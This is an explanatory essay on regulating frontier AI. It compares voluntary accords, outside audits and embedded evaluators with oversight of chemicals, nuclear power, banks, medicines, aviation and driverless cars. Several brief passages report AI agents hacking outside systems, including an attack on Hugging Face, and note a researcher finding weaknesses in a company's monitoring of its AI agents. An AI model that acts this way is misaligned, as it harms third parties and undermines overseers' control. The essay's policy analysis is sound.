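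Cultural capture is subtler. Honest regulators hear the industry's view so often that they come to share it. AI officials would be unusually exposed to this because they would depend on the companies for information about unreleased models and probably for staff, much as American aviation officials came to rely on Boeing's own employees to certify its aircraft. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has shown that cultural capture has happened at the existing AI testing institutes, but the conditions for it already exist, and a well-designed threshold wouldn't change them.

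Moss and Carpenter collect several remedies, including independent academic advisers, staff whose job is to argue against the agency's prevailing view, and careers that don't depend on the regulated industry. For AI, a regulator could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from a common fee, so that no developer chooses its own evaluator. Splitting the work among several agencies is riskier. A company would have to persuade all of them, but if only a few hundred people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, every agency could end up short of experts and more dependent on the companies.

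## Can voluntary promises and outside audits replace law?

Under self-regulation, AI companies write safety rules for themselves and face no legal penalty for breaking them. They can start without waiting for a law and revise the rules as the technology changes, and no president can use the rules to punish a critic. The US government has relied mainly on this approach for frontier AI, so a lot depends on whether companies keep their promises once that becomes expensive, and on whether outsiders can tell if they don't.

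### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to AI far more capable than people. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

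Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
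3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Everyone with a duty under it works for the company, sits on its board or belongs to an audit firm that the company hires. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of what the accord calls for.

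A voluntary promise has some legal force. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised safety controls it didn't have. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise as vague as "robust internal controls", and a company can usually withdraw a promise before breaking it.

The threat of legislation can also push companies to keep their promises, because a scandal would make a law more likely. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Trump weakened that threat on the same day by promising never to stifle the technology's growth. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

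The following week Trump announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan reported in mid-October that the task force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026)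 points out that nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish. Companies could also hire auditors a month before there are any standards to audit against.

The accord doesn't define an independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or leave the biggest risks out of the audit, and still claim to have kept its word. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor argues that careful firms will lose business to careless ones unless somebody sets rules. Both auditors would profit from stricter rules because their firms sell audits, but evidence from Indian factories supports their arguments.

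### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more joined that September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have outsiders test their models before release, protect model weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The administration also planned to pursue bipartisan legislation (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

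In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

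These scores measure what companies can show, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because details would help thieves. But an outsider can't tell that company from one that does nothing, so the promise gives the public little assurance. A high score also doesn't guarantee safe conduct. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the company with the best score, attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

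In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Publishing a safety framework was the easy part of the commitments, yet companies have a mixed record even on that. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. Musk's xAI issued a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish within three months, but took about six. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing a powerful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and no one was responsible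 for deciding who was right.

The deadline still did some good, because several companies published their first frameworks in the two weeks before the Paris summit. A promise to publish something by a set date is easy to check, and a company that misses the date looks bad. The promise to stop developing a dangerous model is much harder to check, since the company defines the danger, runs the tests and interprets the results.

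### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic went further than most developers in September 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports and publicly stated safety goals.

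Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to study the best models. Test results had also been ambiguous, so researchers often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve. And the US government had shown little interest in safety laws, which Anthropic had hoped would eventually bind everyone.

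Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Time magazine that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarms people.

Anthropic's first reason is the logic of the two-company game, in which a company that slows down alone loses customers. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds while others race. The point about ambiguous tests is better, because a company can't sensibly promise to stop at a line if it can't tell whether it has crossed it. Anthropic could still have promised to stop when in doubt.

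Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model, although no promise required it to. So a company can drop a commitment and still act with some care, but rivals and governments can't rely on that care because they don't know when it will end.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary promises. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that failed to.

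Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 American chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used government records of toxic releases to compare each facility's pollution with the level expected for its size and type of business, and then compared members with non-members. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

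King and Lenox concluded that companies with bad records could hide among the good ones, because outsiders couldn't tell from membership whether a company had changed. Nobody assigned companies to the programme at random, so unmeasured differences between members and non-members could explain part of the result. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using later data and a method meant to deal with this problem, found in 2013 that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

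The same two economists also found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If AI companies behave the same way, they will keep promises to prevent embarrassing failures of their own products much more reliably than promises to slow down for everyone else's benefit.

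Nuclear power is the best-known success of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's insurer also charges more for a plant with a poor grade.

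Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to roughly one a year in the 1990s. The decline wasn't all due to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. But Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought INPO had transformed the industry. His title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could lead the public to shut all of them.

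At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer pressure worked much better after the regulator stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant closed and losing money, INPO told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives left.

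INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. Its inspectors visited every plant, a poor grade cost money, and the electricity companies knew that a government agency could shut them down. They also had little to lose by cooperating, because most were local monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has a few companies that would all suffer if one had an accident. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But AI companies compete for the same customers, and no American agency has a general power to shut down a dangerous AI project. Until that changes, the accord looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO, although its outside auditors are an improvement on the chemical industry's first attempt.

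### Auditors who reported what plants wanted

Whether outside auditors help depends on who they work for. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could punish violations. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

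Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. A random 233 of them got a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
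- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- A separate team measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants broke the law and still passed the audit. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

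Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so dishonest auditors can't be the whole explanation for the false reports. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them together. An auditor the plant can't fire might still be lazy without the second measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than AI safety. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent evaluators can disagree about what a model's behaviour means, which makes bias harder to detect.

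The same four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat, which they published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. This time the regulator inspected a random set of plants more than twice as often. Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator did not impose more costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious attempt to solve this problem without a law. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR had six people at the company and that Anthropic could not veto their reports.

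METR is more financially independent than the Gujarat auditors. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies. The companies do give it extensive free access to their models. Its donors include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, so a report that angered Anthropic would not directly reduce METR's income.

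But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

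METR's reports since then partly address this criticism, because they show that METR was willing to embarrass Anthropic even before its embedded team started. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In March, a METR employee who had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents reported several new weaknesses.

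The first report from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

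According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but Anthropic could keep anyone else from checking those conclusions by withholding the evidence.

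Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers speed up. That is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one, but it doesn't explain why no public authority should see the details. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report. The company accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A law could let inspectors read the full evidence and keep it secret.

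Through METR's access, the public still learned something it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company called it plausible that the true figure was above two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

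The review appeared nearly four months after the date of those models. That is a long delay when AI is improving this quickly, though it would be acceptable for a drug that changes little from year to year. METR could do nothing about its finding except publish it.

Anthropic's other main evaluator is Accenture, a large consulting company it chose in September. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the Gujarat auditors didn't depend on any single plant either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)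 concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

OpenAI made the same commitment in September, but the access it gave METR earlier in the year was more limited. In a trial in February and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before they answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The trial covered a single month, while an evaluator present throughout training could notice problems as they develop. The accord gives OpenAI until 31 December to hire an auditor, who need not be embedded.

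### How bank supervisors compare

Amodei's comparison with banking shows what his voluntary version lacks.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who sees the findings? | Who can act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The state regulator | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Experimenters, at random | A central fund | The state regulator | The state regulator |
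| White House accord | The company | Not specified | The company's board committee | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | The public, except for what Anthropic removes | Anthropic |
| American bank supervisors | Public agencies | Public agencies, largely through fees on banks | The agencies and the bank | The agencies |

A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. They can demand its records, and lying to them is a crime. They can also fine the bank, order it to stop a risky practice or remove its executives. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic has none of these powers, and the company could end the arrangement after a report it disliked. That would bring bad publicity, which is some protection while the public is watching.

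Even supervisors with legal powers miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on one group of trades, although one federal agency alone had about 65 examiners inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or 4,000 per examiner. Anthropic has 5,300 employees and METR's team was equivalent to two and a half people, or about 2,100 employees per person. By this crude measure METR's staffing isn't unusually thin, but two and a half people can't cover the range of skills that 65 can.

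Supervisors may also see a danger and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had not used their powers forcefully enough.

Banks have found ways to choose their supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then a giant American mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that a more lenient agency would oversee it. That agency depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. An AI law that let developers choose among government-licensed evaluators could give those evaluators the same incentive to be lenient.

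METR has one advantage over bank supervisors in that it can publish its conclusions. Supervisors must keep most of theirs secret, partly because bad news about a bank can lead customers to withdraw their money and make the bank fail. A safety report can't cause that kind of run on an AI company, so a law could give evaluators a bank supervisor's powers and still let them publish their findings.

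## How have regulators handled other fast-moving technologies?

Officials who oversee a new technology often have to write rules while its inventors are still working out what it can do. Officials have faced this problem with genetic engineering, medicines, aviation, driverless cars and social media, with very different results. The cases differ in who understood the danger, when the regulator acted, what it could force people to do, and the benefits and drawbacks of its action.

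### Why laws arrive late

Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in technology and the law's response to it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The term is confusing in the AI debate because Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the technology down, which is one possible solution to the pacing problem.

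The delay builds up in stages. Somebody has to notice a harm and persuade legislators that it matters. Legislators then have to pass a law, an agency has to write the detailed rules, and companies get time to comply. The British government published its plan for online safety in 2019, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. A six-year delay might be tolerable for a type of aircraft that airlines will fly for thirty years, but a product with a new version every six months would go through twelve versions in that time.

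Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. That is a fair description of computing, but airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, so aviation law has had time to catch up.

Faster legislation would solve only part of the problem. The rest is the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei raises against his own proposal. The British researcher David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new, and by the time they are obvious, people have built businesses, habits and cities around it, so it is hard to change. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with the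 motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. If Parliament had legislated quickly then, it would have dealt with the dust and missed the larger harms that came later.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. There may also be a middle period when some harms are visible and the technology can still be changed. Amodei's reasons for wanting rules now but not in 2023 fit this idea. If he is right, AI's harms have become easier to foresee, but the technology gets harder to change as more businesses depend on it.

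### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974, although nobody had fallen ill, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of gene-splicing.

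The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments had to wait.

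The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding. Private companies were not bound by them, but most followed them anyway. NIH relied on researchers for advice because they understood the technology best. But most of them worked at universities and published their results, so officials and rival scientists could check what they said.

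As evidence grew that the usual laboratory strains were fairly harmless, NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again over the next few years. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

The precautions slowed some research but did not stop the industry. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech, a young company, faced fewer restrictions because it used artificially made DNA, and it succeeded first. American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, only seven years after Asilomar.

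It is harder to say what the rules achieved. This kind of research has caused no known outbreak, but most of the experiments were probably never very dangerous, so there may have been little to prevent. The political benefit is clearer. Congress considered several bills to control the research in the late 1970s and passed none, partly because the guidelines already existed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel then let the research continue with extra safeguards, which is a small but encouraging example of ordinary people deciding a technical question when they had time and access to experts.

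However, the Asilomar organisers left a serious gap by keeping biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in a large weapons programme, and a voluntary pause among scientists could not stop a government that wanted such weapons.

Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. He wrote in 2008 that most of the researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many geneticists now worked for companies. The people who know most about frontier AI also work for companies, and many own shares in them.

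### Medicines

The United States requires pre-market approval for medicines, which means a regulator must judge a product safe before anyone may sell it. Congress introduced a weaker version of this rule in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Companies had to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but could start selling if the agency did not object in time.

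In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, while the company pressed her to approve the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had few cases, mostly because Kelsey had kept the drug off the market.

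Congress responded to the thalidomide scandal in 1962 by passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. The new rule addressed effectiveness, even though the scandal was about safety and FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already blocked thalidomide under the old law. The proposal had been stuck in Congress until public alarm revived it.

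The law made drug companies responsible for producing the evidence. A company still knows its drug better than the FDA does, but it has to hand over the trial results, and the agency employs doctors and statisticians to examine them. If the evidence is poor, the drug stays off the market, so the company has a financial reason to resolve doubts about it.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 drug law in 1973. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and Peltzman blamed the law for most of the fall. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing out on good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones, because doctors had already been quick to abandon drugs that didn't work.

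One good reply is that new drugs were already becoming rarer before 1962, and they also became rarer elsewhere. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in America and about a third in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as far as Britain's without the new rules, the rules roughly halved it. That is a large loss, but smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

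The other reply is based on drugs already on sale before 1962. The FDA asked outside experts to check whether they worked, and by 1984 it had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, so about a third of those with a verdict had failed. Patients had been paying for many of the ineffective products for years, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that the market weeded out bad drugs by itself. Some of the new drugs that disappeared after 1962 were presumably ineffective too.

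Complaints about slow drug approvals eventually led to a new system in the US. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which uses them to hire reviewers and in return promises to decide most applications by a deadline. Approval times roughly halved during the 1990s. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that approvals bunched together in the two months before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those months were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. The FDA disputed the data. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a larger study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 found the same pattern. A hard deadline for approving AI models could have a similar effect, especially if the testers were short of staff.

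Even an unhurried review can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and a company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them has the reaction is about 74% (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). If ten million people then took the drug, about 1,000 would die. The painkiller Vioxx passed the FDA's review in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Regulators therefore also need to monitor products after approval and have the power to revise their decisions.

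### Aviation

Flying has been getting safer for half a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger on a commercial flight had about one chance in 350,000 of dying in an accident or attack between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the risk was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower.

Regulators deserve some of the credit for safer air travel, though better engines, radar and training also helped. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of aircraft. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It doesn't write the rules, so it has no reason to defend them when they fail. Pilots can report their own mistakes, with some protection from punishment, to a system that NASA has run since 1976, so regulators hear about many problems before anyone dies.

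Aircraft became too complicated for the FAA to check every part itself, so it let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft well and cost taxpayers nothing. But Boeing paid their salaries and was in a hurry to sell the 737 MAX, because Airbus already had a competing model.

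Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. The company made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for judging its safety did not fully understand the change. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

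On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The agency estimated that without one, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

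The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and was part of a crisis that cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. The FAA had the strongest power over aircraft of any regulator in the world, yet it failed twice. It approved the MAX partly because it lacked information that Boeing had, and it did too little after the first crash even though it had enough information by then to estimate the danger.

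Congress tightened aircraft certification in 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about critical automated systems, the FAA has to approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and managers can face penalties for pressuring them. The FAA also began inspecting each new MAX itself before delivery, and only started sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025. When a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft within a day and later limited how many Boeing could build. The blowout showed that the law had not fixed the problems in Boeing's factories, but the FAA acted much faster than it had in 2018.

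### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits driverless cars in stages. A testing permit limits how much a company can charge, while a deployment permit lets it sell rides commercially, according to the California DMV (2021), which issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo that September. A second state agency must also approve passenger services. San Francisco had asked that agency to require safety standards first and to expand the services gradually, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

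On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned about it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video but had internet problems; even if that is true, nobody from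 Cruise described the dragging aloud.

According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the agency can suspend a permit immediately when the risk to the public is unreasonable, and the suspension has no set end. The DMV did not need a trial or a new law to act against Cruise. Cruise could still test its cars with a human safety driver, so it had a way to show that it had fixed the problem.

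Cruise later admitted giving a false report to the federal road safety agency and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The sum was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had invested in the business. Losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and resources needed and an "increasingly competitive" market, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). The company didn't blame the suspension, but by then Cruise had lost a year in its competition with Waymo.

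By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, or about three crashes for every million miles.

A company's figures about its own product need checking, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has checked Waymo's. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*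 (2026) points out.

The check was possible only because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. Companies must report crashes but not how far their cars have driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the distance. The researchers also had to sort hundreds of crash reports by hand. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the results, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction zone incident had caused no injuries or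 collisions.

The same fault had appeared before. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year after making changes that evidently didn't work. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

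The ban is consistent with the injury data. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates for ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about the roads where the cars failed. A car can also be safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault. Waymo's cars seem to prevent about three injury crashes per million miles on city streets, so banning all of its rides would probably have led to more injuries. The DMV banned only the freeway rides, which kept most of the benefit while it dealt with the fault.

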